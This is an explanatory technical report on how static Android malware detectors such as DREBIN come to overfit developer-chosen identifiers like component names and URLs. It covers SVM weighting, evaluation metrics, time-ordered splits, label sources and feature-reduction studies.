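# Overfitting to component names, URLs and other identifiers in static malware detection

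## Which features of an Android app are only identifiers?

Static malware detection means judging whether a program is malicious from the contents of its files, without running it. A detector extracts static features, such as the permissions an app requests or the web addresses in its code, and a machine-learning model uses them to classify the app as malicious or benign. The method needs little enough computation to be used on very large collections of apps. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, reviewed 158 published Android malware detectors and found that 82% rely on static features alone.

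Many features of an Android app are text that its developer made up. A developer can rename a class or move to another web address without changing what the app does. A model that has learned to associate the old string with malware may score well on apps from the same collection as its training data, but miss the next version of the same malware. This is called overfitting because the model has fitted details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Most work on the problem concerns Android, and much of it starts from the detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced in *DREBIN*, which is still one of the most widely used baselines.

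### Inside an Android package

An Android phone installs an app from an APK, an archive of everything the app needs at run time. *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024) lists the main parts of an APK. The manifest is always named `AndroidManifest.xml`. One or more `classes.dex` files hold the app's compiled Java or Kotlin code. Separate folders hold interface resources, native C and C++ libraries, other files, and the developer's certificate and signature.

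DREBIN takes its features only from the manifest and the compiled code. Arp and colleagues wanted a detector that could run on the phone itself, and a single pass over these two sources is quick. An analysis on the phone took ten seconds on average. This approach mostly misses code in native libraries and code that an app downloads after installation, though it may still detect the call that loads such code.

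The developer declares an app's components in its manifest. Components are the points at which a user or Android can enter the app. *Application fundamentals*, part of Android Developers' official documentation, lists four types. An activity is a single screen, such as one for composing an email. A service does long-running work without a screen, such as playing music in the background. A broadcast receiver responds to announcements, many of them from the system, such as a low-battery warning. A content provider gives other apps controlled access to a store of data, such as the user's contacts. Android cannot start an activity, service or content provider that the manifest omits, so the manifest is a reliable list of these. It may not list every receiver, because an app can also create receivers in code.

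Every declared component has the name of its class, such as `com.example.myapp.MainActivity` in Android Developers' *App manifest overview*. The first part, `com.example.myapp`, is the app's namespace, which Android fills in if the developer writes only `.MainActivity`. Two unrelated apps that each have a `MainActivity` will therefore normally have different full names for it. Android uses the name to find the class, but the name doesn't affect what the class does.

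The manifest also lists the permissions an app requests, the hardware it uses and its intent filters. An intent is a message used to request an action from a component, and an intent filter specifies which intents a component accepts.

### DREBIN's eight feature sets

DREBIN represents an app as eight sets of strings, four from the manifest (S1 to S4) and four from the compiled code (S5 to S8). In the table, an API call is a call to a function that Android supplies.

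| Set | Contents | Example | Who fixes the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Hardware the app requests | `android.hardware.telephony` | Android |
| S2 | Permissions the app requests | `SEND_SMS` | Android or a developer |
| S3 | Component names | `com.example.myapp.MainActivity` | A developer |
| S4 | Intents the app's filters accept | `BOOT_COMPLETED` | Android or a developer |
| S5 | API calls that require a permission | `sendTextMessage()` | Android |
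| S6 | Permissions the code actually uses | `SEND_SMS` | Android |
| S7 | API calls frequent in malware | `getDeviceId()` | Android |
| S8 | IP addresses, hostnames and URLs | `lebar.gicp.net` | A developer |

Before training, the software collects every distinct string in the training apps into a vocabulary. Each string carries a prefix for its set, so `SEND_SMS` as a requested permission and `SEND_SMS` as a used permission are separate entries. The software then represents each app as a vector with one position per entry, which is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not.

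The classifier is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Treating each training app as a point in space, it looks for the flat boundary that separates malicious from benign apps with the widest margin. What comes out is a weight w for every string s in the vocabulary, and the score of an app x is a plain sum:

f(x) = Σ w(s), over all vocabulary strings s that x contains

The detector classifies an app as malware if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. A malware family is a group of malicious apps with common code or origin. In the FakeInstaller family, whose apps send expensive text messages, the features that added most to the score on average were `sendSMS` (1.12), the requested permission `SEND_SMS` (0.84) and `android.hardware.telephony` (0.57).

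Suppose the vocabulary consists of `SEND_SMS`, `BOOT_COMPLETED`, `getDeviceId()` and `com.example.game.UpdateService`. A malicious app with all of these except `BOOT_COMPLETED` has the vector (1, 0, 1, 1). If its author only renames the service to `com.example.game.SyncService`, the vector becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). The score no longer includes the old name's weight, and the new name adds nothing because it isn't in the vocabulary. If the old name had a large positive weight, the score may fall below the threshold even though the app's behavior hasn't changed.

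Real vocabularies are very large. DREBIN's had roughly 545,000 entries, and in *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extracted more than two million from a larger collection. Each app contains very few of them. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware with labels from expert reports, apps have an average of 99.1 DREBIN-style features and a median of 79. Most entries are also rare. The *McNdroid* benchmark (2026) starts with 501,525 static features and keeps 2,390 after dropping those with a variance under 0.001. For a binary feature, this cut-off removes strings found in fewer than about one app in a thousand, along with the few found in nearly every app.

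### Strings that Android fixes and strings that developers choose

Minnei and colleagues divide the eight feature sets by who defines the strings. Hardware components, both kinds of API call and used permissions (S1, S5, S6 and S7) are framework-defined features, which come from Android's own fixed lists. Component names and network addresses (S3 and S8) come from the developer. The model that Minnei and colleagues tested had only 423 framework-defined strings, compared with 13,370 activity names.

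Requested permissions and intent filters (S2 and S4) contain both strings defined by Android and strings invented by developers. Android defines the permission `SEND_SMS`, but an app can also define its own permissions to protect its components, such as `com.example.myapp.permission.ENGAGE_HYPERSPACE`, the example in Android Developers' *Define a custom app permission*. An intent filter can name an Android event such as `BOOT_COMPLETED`, which a phone broadcasts after restarting, or an action that a developer invented. Minnei and colleagues classify both sets as developer-defined, while acknowledging that they also contain Android's strings.

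*A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (Daoudi, Allix and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition. It counts only component names and network addresses, which it calls "id-features", yet these make up at least 88.9% of the features in each of its four datasets. It defines them as strings that the developer chooses and that need not mean anything outside the app they come from, so someone can change them without altering what the app does. This report uses "identifier feature" in that sense, which also includes a custom permission, provided that the same developer controls every app that uses it.

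Whether a feature is only an identifier depends mostly on how much a malware author loses by changing it. Giving up `SEND_SMS` means giving up sending premium text messages, whereas renaming a service loses nothing, and simple obfuscation tools do it automatically. Network addresses fall somewhere between. A hostname doesn't determine an app's behaviour, but a malicious app that reports to a server needs a working address, so changing the address means setting up another one. Features defined by the Android framework also have weaknesses. New Android versions add some API calls and retire others about once a year, and techniques such as reflection (calling a function through a name assembled at run time) can hide calls from static analysis.

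Arp and colleagues collected component names deliberately, because the names "may help to identify well-known components of malware". They gave the example of DroidKungFu, a malware family in which several variants had services with the same names. They collected network addresses for a similar reason, since some might belong to botnets and so recur across malicious apps. Both choices are reasonable as long as malware authors reuse their code without editing it. In discussing the limitations of their 2014 work, Arp and colleagues warned that renaming activities and components between training and detection could impair useful features, and they proposed frequent retraining on representative data.

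### How researchers score a detector

DREBIN's 2014 evaluation used 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps from August 2010 to October 2012. DREBIN detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign apps. At the same false-positive rate, three earlier static methods detected between 10% and 50%. Nine of ten commercial antivirus scanners also detected less malware than DREBIN, although they wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the benign apps.

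How useful a detector is depends on its detection rate, its false-positive rate and how common malware is. Suppose a detector with DREBIN's 2014 rates scans 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious apps | 94 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) |
| 900 benign apps | 9 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector catches: 94 of 100, or 0.94. The false-positive rate is the share of benign apps that it flags, 9 of 900, or 0.01. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, here 94 of 103, or 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean,

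F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.93. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

Changing the mix of benign and malicious apps has a large effect on precision. It doesn't affect recall or the false-positive rate, because each is calculated from only one class. If the test set had 100 benign apps instead of 900, the same detector would raise one false alarm, precision would rise to 0.99 and F1 to 0.96. If malware made up 4.3% of all apps, as in the 2014 dataset, precision would be about 0.81, so nearly one alarm in five would be false. Tegegn and Rubin measured the effect on six published detectors. When they replaced an even mix in the test set with nine benign apps for each malicious one, F1 fell by 19.7% on average and recall did not change. Kan and colleagues also chose 10%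 malware, a rough average of estimates that ranged from 6% to 16.3%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the ratio of benign to malicious apps in the test set.

### Random and time-ordered splits

A test is only informative if the detector has not trained on the apps in it. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing, and averaged the results of ten such splits. Cross-validation, another common procedure, also splits the apps at random, but uses each portion in turn as the test set.

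A random split keeps each app out of either the training set or the test set but ignores dates, so a detector may train on a malicious app from October 2012 and be tested on its predecessor from March 2011. It will also have trained on at least one member of nearly every malware family in the test set. Arp and colleagues tested the effect of this by withholding one family at a time from training. DREBIN had difficulty detecting a family with no training samples, but adding ten raised average detection by more than 25%. The researchers attributed the gain to the way families grow, often by repackaging the same app with slight modifications. A model can therefore score well on a random split by recognising relatives of its training apps, and a service name that the relatives share works as well for this as any other feature.

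In a time-ordered split, every training app is older than every test app, as in actual use. Kan and colleagues also require that the benign and malicious apps in each test period come from the same dates, and that the proportion of malware be realistic. Dates matter because if a dataset's malware were mostly older than its benign apps, an API call that Android introduced in between would separate the classes very well, since most of the malware predates it. This is a spurious correlation, because the call predicts the label in that dataset for reasons unrelated to malicious behaviour.

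Researchers choose different periods for training and testing. Kan and colleagues train on apps from 2014 and test month by month through 2018. Minnei and colleagues train on apps from 2017 to 2019 and test on nine later quarters. Tegegn and Rubin train on two years of apps, test on the next two, and repeat this for several starting years. Any difference between the training apps and the apps the detector is later used on is a distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time.

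A time-ordered test yields a series of scores, one per period. To condense the series into one number, Kan and colleagues introduced AUT, for area under time. For N periods with scores P(1) to P(N), it is the average height of the line that joins them:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.65, and so do scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, although only the first detector is decaying fast. This is a good reason to calculate AUT over shorter windows too, as Kan and colleagues do.

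### Where the labels come from

Hundreds of thousands of apps are too many to inspect by hand, so most researchers take their labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through more than 70 commercial antivirus scanners and reports how many flag it. Many take the apps from AndroZoo, a research collection of over 24 million Android packages.

The scanners often disagree, so each team sets a threshold. Arp and colleagues consulted ten scanners, called an app malicious if at least two flagged it, and left out adware. The four later studies call an app benign if no scanner flags it, but their thresholds for malware differ: at least four detections for Kan and colleagues, five for Tegegn and Rubin, six for Daoudi and colleagues, and ten for Minnei and colleagues. They leave out greyware, meaning apps with at least one detection but fewer than the threshold. Kan and colleagues excluded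 about 9% of AndroZoo this way. An app with seven detections is malware in three of these studies and left out of the fourth. This makes the labels more trustworthy but probably makes the test easier than real use, where a detector must also classify greyware.

Labels can also become outdated, because antivirus companies may revise a verdict as late as two years after an app appears. AndroZoo's records date from the first scan, so Tegegn and Rubin fetched fresh reports for all their apps in January 2025. Even fresh reports miss malware that no scanner recognises yet, so a recall of 94% on these labels applies only to malware that several antivirus products already detect.

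## How does training come to put weight on names and URLs?

DREBIN learns from vectors of 1s and 0s that don't distinguish a permission the malware needs to make money, such as `SEND_SMS`, from a name somebody typed, such as `com.example.game.UpdateService`. The weight of a string therefore depends only on which apps contain it.

### Minimising average error

Most detectors learn by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the weights that make the average error on the training apps as small as possible. For n training apps, the quantity to minimise is

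R = 1/n × Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

where f(x_i) is the score of app i, y_i is its label (+1 for malicious, −1 for benign), and the loss is a penalty that grows as the score moves towards the wrong side. The sum covers apps of every date at once. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, blame this pooling for much of the decay in Android detectors, because it favours correlations that are "predictive on average but unstable over time".

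Suppose a training set has 1,000 malicious apps from each of two years. A suspicious API call occurs in 500 of them each year. A service name occurs in 900 in the first year and 100 in the second. Neither occurs in any benign app. Each occurs in 1,000 of the 2,000 malicious apps, so on its own each would reduce the average error by the same amount. The average doesn't include the dates, which would show that the name is becoming less common. Machine-learning researchers call a feature like the service name, which predicts the label through a spurious correlation, a shortcut.

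### How a linear SVM sets a weight

A linear SVM minimises the error on its training apps while also keeping its weights small:

½ Σ w_j² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)), where f(x) = b + Σ w_j x_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j, and x_j is 1 if the app contains that feature and 0 otherwise. The bias b is the score of an app with no known features. Adding a bias and comparing the total with zero is equivalent to comparing the plain sum of weights with a threshold. An app adds nothing to the loss if it is on the correct side of the boundary and its score is at least 1 in absolute value. The first sum is a form of regularisation, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The constant C sets how heavily errors count relative to this sum.

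At the minimum, every weight is a sum over the training apps:

w_j = Σ α_i y_i x_ij, with α_i between 0 and C

The number α_i measures how much app i influences the position of the boundary. For an app on the correct side, it is 0 if the score is above 1 in size, from 0 to C if the score is exactly 1, and C if the score is below 1. It is also C for any app on the wrong side. Since y_i is +1 for malicious apps and −1 for benign ones, an app with a nonzero α_i raises the weight of each feature it contains if it is malicious and lowers it if it is benign.

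Suppose four malicious apps have α values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. All four contain the same service name, which no benign app has, so the name's weight is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = +1.0. All four also request a certain permission, but so do three benign apps with α values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the permission's weight is 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2. The name has five times the weight of the permission, even though the malware needs the permission but not the name.

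The weights that Arp and colleagues published fit this arithmetic. In GoldDream, a spyware family with 69 apps in the 2014 data, the hostname `lebar.gicp.net` added 0.93 to the score on average. The permission `READ_PHONE_STATE`, which many benign apps also request, added 0.50 to 0.55 in three other families. A string from Android's own lists can also get a large weight if few benign apps contain it. The largest contribution in the published list was 2.02, from `SIG_STR`, an intent that many DroidKungFu apps use to start a malicious service.

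The formula also gives the same weight to any two features found in exactly the same training apps. If every app in a family has the same service name and makes the same telltale API call, and no other app has either, the SVM weights the name as heavily as the call.

### Code reuse makes names informative

Component names help predict malware because malware authors copy code, often by repackaging the same app, and have little reason to rename a working service they copy. Full component names normally differ between unrelated developers, so a match is good evidence of shared code, and if the earlier app was malicious, the later one probably is too. Daoudi and colleagues suggest that this code reuse may explain DREBIN's good scores.

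A name can stay the same even when the code works differently. Zheng and colleagues decompiled two versions of Airpush, an adware family. In the 2014 version, a timer triggered a component called `NotifyService` every 24 hours. After Android 8.0 restricted background work, a later version triggered `NotifyService` from a broadcast receiver instead. A detector that had learned the name could still benefit from it, provided its package prefix had also stayed the same.

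Shared software kits have a similar effect. A kit for showing advertisements or taking payments may include its own activities, and any app that uses the kit unmodified declares them under the same names. One influential activity name in Daoudi and colleagues' 2019 data, `com.e4a.runtime.android.mainactivity`, looks like part of a general runtime library rather than a single app. A kit's name predicts malware only while malware authors use the kit more than other developers do.

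Repackaging complicates this further, because the new package contains names from both the original app and the malicious addition. FakeInstaller, for instance, hides in copies of popular apps. If the original app is in the benign training data, its names occur in both classes and their terms tend to cancel. If it isn't, the SVM may give a harmless game's activity names positive weights.

Tegegn and Rubin tested how well package names alone can identify malware. They listed the packages that each app's classes belong to (the class `App.OrderBuzz.Cache` belongs to `App.OrderBuzz`) and trained a linear SVM on the 1,000 most informative package names. This deliberately naive detector performed about as well as the six published detectors in their study, and sometimes better, even though they had kept only one version of each app to limit duplicates.

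### Memorising individual apps

Many names occur in only one training app, and a model can use them to memorise the training labels. If every training app has a string that no other app has, the model can classify them all correctly by giving each of these strings a weight of +1 if its app is malicious and −1 if it is benign, with the bias and all other weights set to zero. This method would work just as well if the labels were shuffled at random, so a perfect score on the training data would be no evidence that the model had learned anything about malware.

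More generally, fitting n labels with p weights resembles solving n equations in p unknowns. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) uses this comparison to show that a ridge classifier, a linear model that fits the labels as numbers, can match random labels once p reaches n, if no app's equation is redundant. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the classical count of how many labellings of n points a flat boundary through the origin can produce in p dimensions:

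2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to p − 1

This holds for points in general position, meaning they have no special alignment. Four points have 16 possible labellings. A linear model can produce 8 of them with two features, 14 with three, and all 16 with four.

Daoudi and colleagues' 2019 dataset had 1,230,854 features for 191,219 apps, more than six per app. A linear model with that many features might be able to fit any labelling of the apps, but this isn't guaranteed, because two apps with identical strings always get the same score. Most of the features are component names and network addresses. Without them, only 70,434 features remain, too few for a linear model to fit every possible labelling of the apps.

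Memorisation does not necessarily make a classifier generalise badly. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (2020) proves a bound on the test error of maximum-margin classifiers that fit all their training data, and observes that such models can generalise well even when some labels are wrong. In malware detection, a name that never occurs again adds nothing to any later score, so its weight does no direct harm. It does harm indirectly, because if an app's own name already puts it safely on the right side of the boundary, the app's α is smaller and its permissions and API calls gain less weight.

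### What regularisation prevents

An SVM penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours features that many apps share. Suppose nine malicious apps all request one permission, and the weights of the permission and the app's name must add up to 1 for each app. If each app has its own name, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the permission gets 0.9 and each name gets 0.1. With m such apps, each name gets 1/(m + 1). If all nine apps have the same name, the name and the permission occur in the same apps, so each gets 0.5. Renaming an app then removes half of its total instead of a tenth.

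Regularisation therefore strongly restrains names that occur once but does little to restrain names that a whole family reuses. The limit on α has a similar effect, because a name found in a single app can never have a weight larger than C, while a name found in k malicious apps can reach k × C. Lowering C tightens these limits equally for names, permissions and API calls. Discarding rare strings before training, as *McNdroid* does, also removes one-off names and keeps common ones.

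Another form of regularisation is to stop training early. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) illustrates why this can help, using logistic regression, another linear method, on 500 artificial examples with 500 features. Each label was a random draw from a known probability. The model's estimates of those probabilities improved at first, then got worse as it memorised the labels, so stopping early would have given better estimates. However, a name shared by hundreds of malicious apps is among the strongest patterns in the data, so a model is likely to learn it long before it starts to memorise single apps.

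### Shortcuts when better features are available

A model may use names even when permissions and API calls are enough to separate the classes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this problem with images in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their standard example, most cows are photographed on grass and most camels on sand. Classifiers still use the background, even though it only usually matches the animal and the animal's shape identifies it perfectly.

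In the simplest version, with one number for shape and one for background, a maximum-margin classifier does ignore the background. Real images differ because separating more of them by shape takes larger weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority and relying on shape to correct the exceptions. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the images by shape. If the background has the value +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

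1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r is small. At r = 0.04, the background has a weight of at least 0.6, so reversing it changes the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image at the margin of 1. At r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

Every one of these images has a background, but most apps lack any particular component name. Renaming a component also reduces the name's contribution to zero instead of reversing it. But permissions and API calls do not separate malware from benign apps perfectly, so names give a detector information it would otherwise lack. This makes the reliance on names easier to explain than the reliance on backgrounds.

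Nagarajan and colleagues also found that duplicates alone can strengthen a shortcut. They built a dataset in which half the examples agreed with the shortcut and half disagreed, then copied the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information about shape and did not move the maximum-margin boundary. Neural networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the shortcut, because the first steps of training follow the average of all examples and later steps correct this reliance very slowly. A malware collection full of repackaged apps resembles the copied dataset.

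### Names outside the vocabulary

Since a name outside the vocabulary adds nothing to the score, renaming a component can be enough to change the verdict. Take a detector with a bias of −1.0 that flags any app with a score above zero:

| | Known variant | Renamed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Activity name | +1.5 | 0 |
| First generic feature | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Second generic feature | +0.3 | +0.3 |
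| Score | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Verdict | Malicious | Benign |

The two apps do exactly the same things. The generic features still point towards malware, but they add up to only 0.7, not enough to overcome the bias. Daoudi and colleagues got a real malicious app past DREBIN by changing one activity name.

The problem affects any feature drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) gives the example of software libraries that appear only after training. Some systems avoid a vocabulary by using feature hashing, in which a formula assigns any string, including a new one, to one of a fixed number of positions. *McNdroid* does this for web domains and file paths recorded while apps run. Hashing gives a new domain a position, but the weight there was learned from whichever training strings were assigned to it, so it carries no real information about the new domain.

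Across many apps, recall depends on how many malicious apps still have a known name. If the detector catches 98% of those apps and 50% of the rest, then

recall = 0.98 × q + 0.50 × (1 − q)

where q is the share of malicious apps with a known name. At q = 0.8, recall is 88.4%. At q = 0.4 it is 69.2%. The detector is no worse than before at catching either kind of app, and recall has still fallen by 19.2 percentage points because the mix has changed. The rates are invented, though Kan and colleagues did find that DREBIN performs much worse on apps newer than its training data.

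Retraining a detector on its old vocabulary can work almost as well as updating the vocabulary, even when apps contain many new names. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, followed Android apps from 2015 to 2021, as the number of distinct strings grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million. They retrained one detector every month on a fixed list of 20,000 strings from early 2015, and another on a list that they refreshed each time. The two performed almost equally well throughout, even though only about 2,100 strings on the fixed list still occurred in any app by the end. A third detector, which they never retrained, got steadily worse. This suggests that an ageing detector declines mainly because the weights on its existing features no longer suit newer apps, and less because it lacks new names.

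### Why recall may suffer more than precision

When none of an app's strings are in the vocabulary, its score is the bias. Training data usually contain far more benign apps than malicious ones, which tends to make the bias negative. Suppose 90% of the training apps are benign and no feature helps to tell the classes apart. An SVM then minimizes its average loss by giving every app a score of −1, which classifies them all as benign. When the bias is negative, a malicious app is detected only if its features add enough to the score to outweigh it, and a name outside the vocabulary adds nothing.

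Precision can stay high while recall falls. In the example with 88.4% recall, suppose the detector scans 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious, and raises nine false alarms. Its precision is 0.91. If recall falls to 69.2% and the nine false alarms remain, precision drops only to 0.88.

How much malware a detector misses also depends on its cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can raise recall but reduce precision. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) reports a DREBIN-style classifier with a precision of 0.931 and a recall of 0.657 at a cut-off of 0.5. With a tuned cut-off of −0.215, precision was 0.846 and recall 0.842. When a precise detector misses a third of malware, the cause may therefore be a strict cut-off rather than the names.

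Benign apps also lose evidence when their developers adopt new names and libraries. Suppose a benign messaging app gets +0.8 and +0.4 from features related to text messages, and −0.6 from the name of a library common in benign apps. With a bias of −1.0, it scores −0.4. If it switches to an unknown library, its score rises to +0.2 and the detector raises a false alarm. So although recall is likely to suffer more than precision, this isn't guaranteed. In 2014, Arp and colleagues saw both kinds of mistake with DREBIN. Most of its false alarms were benign apps that used text messages and sensitive data and had few features typical of benign software. DREBIN also missed many apps from Gappusin, a family that mainly downloads other malware. Their code often contained the hostname of the family's server, but they had too few other malicious features for DREBIN to flag them.

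## Which features does a trained detector rely on?

A detector may give almost no weight to most of the names in its vocabulary, so the vocabulary alone doesn't show which features it relies on. To find out, Daoudi and colleagues rebuilt DREBIN, which uses a linear SVM, and for each of four datasets trained it on 80% of the apps and tested it on the rest. Three datasets consist of AndroZoo apps from 2017, 2018 and 2019, each with 15,892 malicious apps and between 175,327 and 297,272 benign ones. The fourth approximates the 2014 data with the original 5,560 malicious apps, the 57,307 original benign apps that the researchers could still find, and 66,146 other benign apps from the same period.

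| Dataset | Features | Identifier features | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,230,854 | 94.3% | 0.974 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| 2018 | 1,331,583 | 90.0% | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.925 |
| 2017 | 1,486,191 | 89.2% | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| 2010–2012 | 389,957 | 89.0% | 0.933 | 0.955 | 0.944 |

DREBIN's eight kinds of feature still worked well on apps released years after it was designed, as long as the SVM was trained on apps from the same period. The scores don't measure whether the strings the SVM learned from one year's apps would still help it classify the next year's.

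### How few features are enough

Daoudi and colleagues used two procedures to shrink the feature set. In one, they trained the SVM on all features, used its weights to rank the features by contribution, and then trained new SVMs on the top feature, the top two, and so on until F1 reached 0.8. They did this for ten different splits, pooled the ten sets, and discarded every feature they could remove without lowering the score.

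The other procedure ranks features by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether an app has a feature reduces uncertainty about its label:

gain = H(label) − H(label | feature)

H is entropy in bits. The researchers added features in this order until F1 was within 0.01 of the full detector's score, then once more discarded any features that made no difference.

| | 2019 | 2018 | 2017 | 2010–2012 |
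|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept by weight | 19 | 156 | 158 | 188 |
| Identifiers among them | 21% | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| F1 | 0.908 | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| Features kept by information gain | 73 | 1,183 | 241 | 296 |
| F1 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

The SVM can match or nearly match its full performance with less than 0.1% of its features. The scores may be slightly too high, because the apps used to select the features were also used in the evaluation. Even so, almost all of the million or so names and addresses are redundant. With the 4,000 features of highest information gain, performance was close to that of the full set. In three of the four datasets, adding more features made performance worse at some point, and the SVM sometimes needed up to a million more to recover.

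The few identifiers that remain can still be influential. The 19 features kept for 2019 include four activity names, such as `com.silverbat.knightage.temmidlet`. The other 15 are permissions and API calls. Several of these fit what malware does, because they read the phone number, the subscriber's identity or the list of accounts, or run a system command. In the other three datasets, most of the features kept by weight are identifiers.

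These percentages partly reflect the vocabulary, where about nine in ten features are identifiers. In 2018, roughly 95 of the 1.2 million identifiers made the list (one in 12,600), compared with about 61 of the 134,000 other features (one in 2,200). An identifier was therefore much less likely to be useful than a permission or an API call, but identifiers still made up most of the list because there were so many of them.

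Neither list includes everything the full detector uses. If a service name and an API call occur in the same apps, the procedure can discard either one, even though the full SVM gives weight to both. A detector may also perform well with only one type of feature, as Tegegn and Rubin's package-name classifier did. A trained detector may therefore use features that it would not need if someone retrained it without them.

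### A single renamed activity

Changing an app and rerunning the same detector directly tests what the detector uses. Daoudi and colleagues took a malicious app that contained one identifier from the 2019 list, the activity `com.silverbat.knightage.temmidlet`. DREBIN classified the app as malware. They then gave the activity an arbitrary name, which did not affect how the app worked, and DREBIN classified the app as benign.

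Renaming a component removes only the name's weight from the app's score. If the app is then no longer detected, that weight must have been at least as large as the margin by which the score exceeded the threshold, and the app's other features were not enough for a detection.

The test shows that DREBIN's verdict depended on a component name for one app. It doesn't show how often renaming lets malware evade DREBIN, because the researchers chose an app they knew contained an influential name, and its score may have been close to the threshold. Estimating that rate would require renaming components in a random sample of detected malware and counting how many apps then escape detection.

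### One API call, one malware family

For each dataset, Daoudi and colleagues also trained an SVM on only the feature with the highest information gain. Android defines each of these features or supplies the code it belongs to. In the table, `getSystemService` is a call that gives an app access to services such as location and notifications, and `performAction` belongs to a support library for accessibility functions.

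| Dataset | Feature | Malicious apps with it | Benign apps with it | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | `getSystemService` | 17.3% | 97.7% | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| 2018 | `getSystemService` | 38.6% | 98.0% | 0.614 | 0.622 | 0.618 |
| 2017 | `performAction` | 8.8% | 69.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2012 | `SEND_SMS` | 53.4% | 4.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An SVM trained on a single yes-or-no feature can only divide the apps into two groups, and it in effect gives each group the label of its majority. In 2019, about 13,100 malicious apps and 4,000 benign ones lacked the `getSystemService` call, so the SVM flagged every app without it. Its recall was therefore 82.7%, the share of malware without the call. Knowing whether an app has this call reduces the uncertainty about its label from 0.41 to 0.18 bits, an information gain of about 0.24 bits. A component name found in 100 malicious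 apps and no benign ones would have a gain of only 0.002 bits.

In 2017, benign apps outnumbered malicious ones both among apps with `performAction` and among those without it (about 84,000 to 14,500), so the SVM classified every app as benign and detected no malware. The same happened with `SEND_SMS`. Malicious apps were more than twelve times as likely to have this feature, but it still occurred in more benign apps than malicious ones. The zeros in the table therefore don't mean that these features are useless in combination with others.

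DREBIN's list of suspicious API calls includes `getSystemService`, yet in 2018 and 2019 the absence of this call indicated malware. The malware family jiagu may explain this. Its share of malware rose from 28.3% in 2017 to 50.2% in 2018 and 78.6% in 2019, while the share of malware without `getSystemService` rose from 24.9% to 61.4% and then 82.7%. Jiagu is also the name of a packer from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. A packer encrypts an app's code and decrypts it when the app runs, so static analysis finds few of its API calls. If the family label mainly marks apps that use this packer, the missing call is a sign of packing, which legitimate developers also use to protect their code.

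When one family dominates a dataset, a detector can score well with only a few features. A detector that caught every jiagu app but no other malware, and raised no false alarms, would have a recall equal to jiagu's share of the malware. Its F1 would be 0.88 in 2019, 0.67 in 2018 and 0.44 in 2017. A few features that recognise jiagu could therefore push F1 above 0.8 in 2019, but in the other two years the detector also had to recognise other malware to reach that score. This is probably why 19 features were enough for 2019 and the other datasets needed more than 150. Daoudi and colleagues also suggest that the family explains the high scores for 2019. Jiagu's dominance may also be why identifiers make up a low share of that year's list, so the more varied datasets, where the share is 60% to 77%, are better evidence of how much DREBIN relies on identifiers.

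`getSystemService` also shows that what a framework-defined feature indicates can depend on the dataset. In the 2010–2012 data, 81.6% of malicious apps and 72% of benign apps contained the call, so its presence pointed slightly towards malware, the reverse of 2019. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) explains that whether a permission pushes a classifier towards "malware" likewise depends on how it correlates with the label in the dataset. In some classifiers, the same permission can also push one app towards "malware" and another towards "benign", depending on each app's other permissions.

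### What the weights of an SVM can show

DREBIN explains each detection by listing the app's features with the largest positive weights, usually the top five. For a fixed linear detector, these weights give the exact effect of removing a string. They are less useful for judging how much a feature contributed to a decision.

One of the DroidKungFu apps that Daoudi and colleagues examined contained the intent `SIG_STR`, which had a weight of 0.966. That weight alone does not show whether the intent determined the classification, which also depends on the app's other features. Malicious apps in the ten largest families of the 2010–2012 test set had from 4 to more than 100 features with positive weights. If an app has five features with weights of 0.5 and another hundred with weights of 0.1, the top five contribute 2.5 and the rest contribute 10, so an explanation that lists only the top five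 omits four fifths of the evidence for malware.

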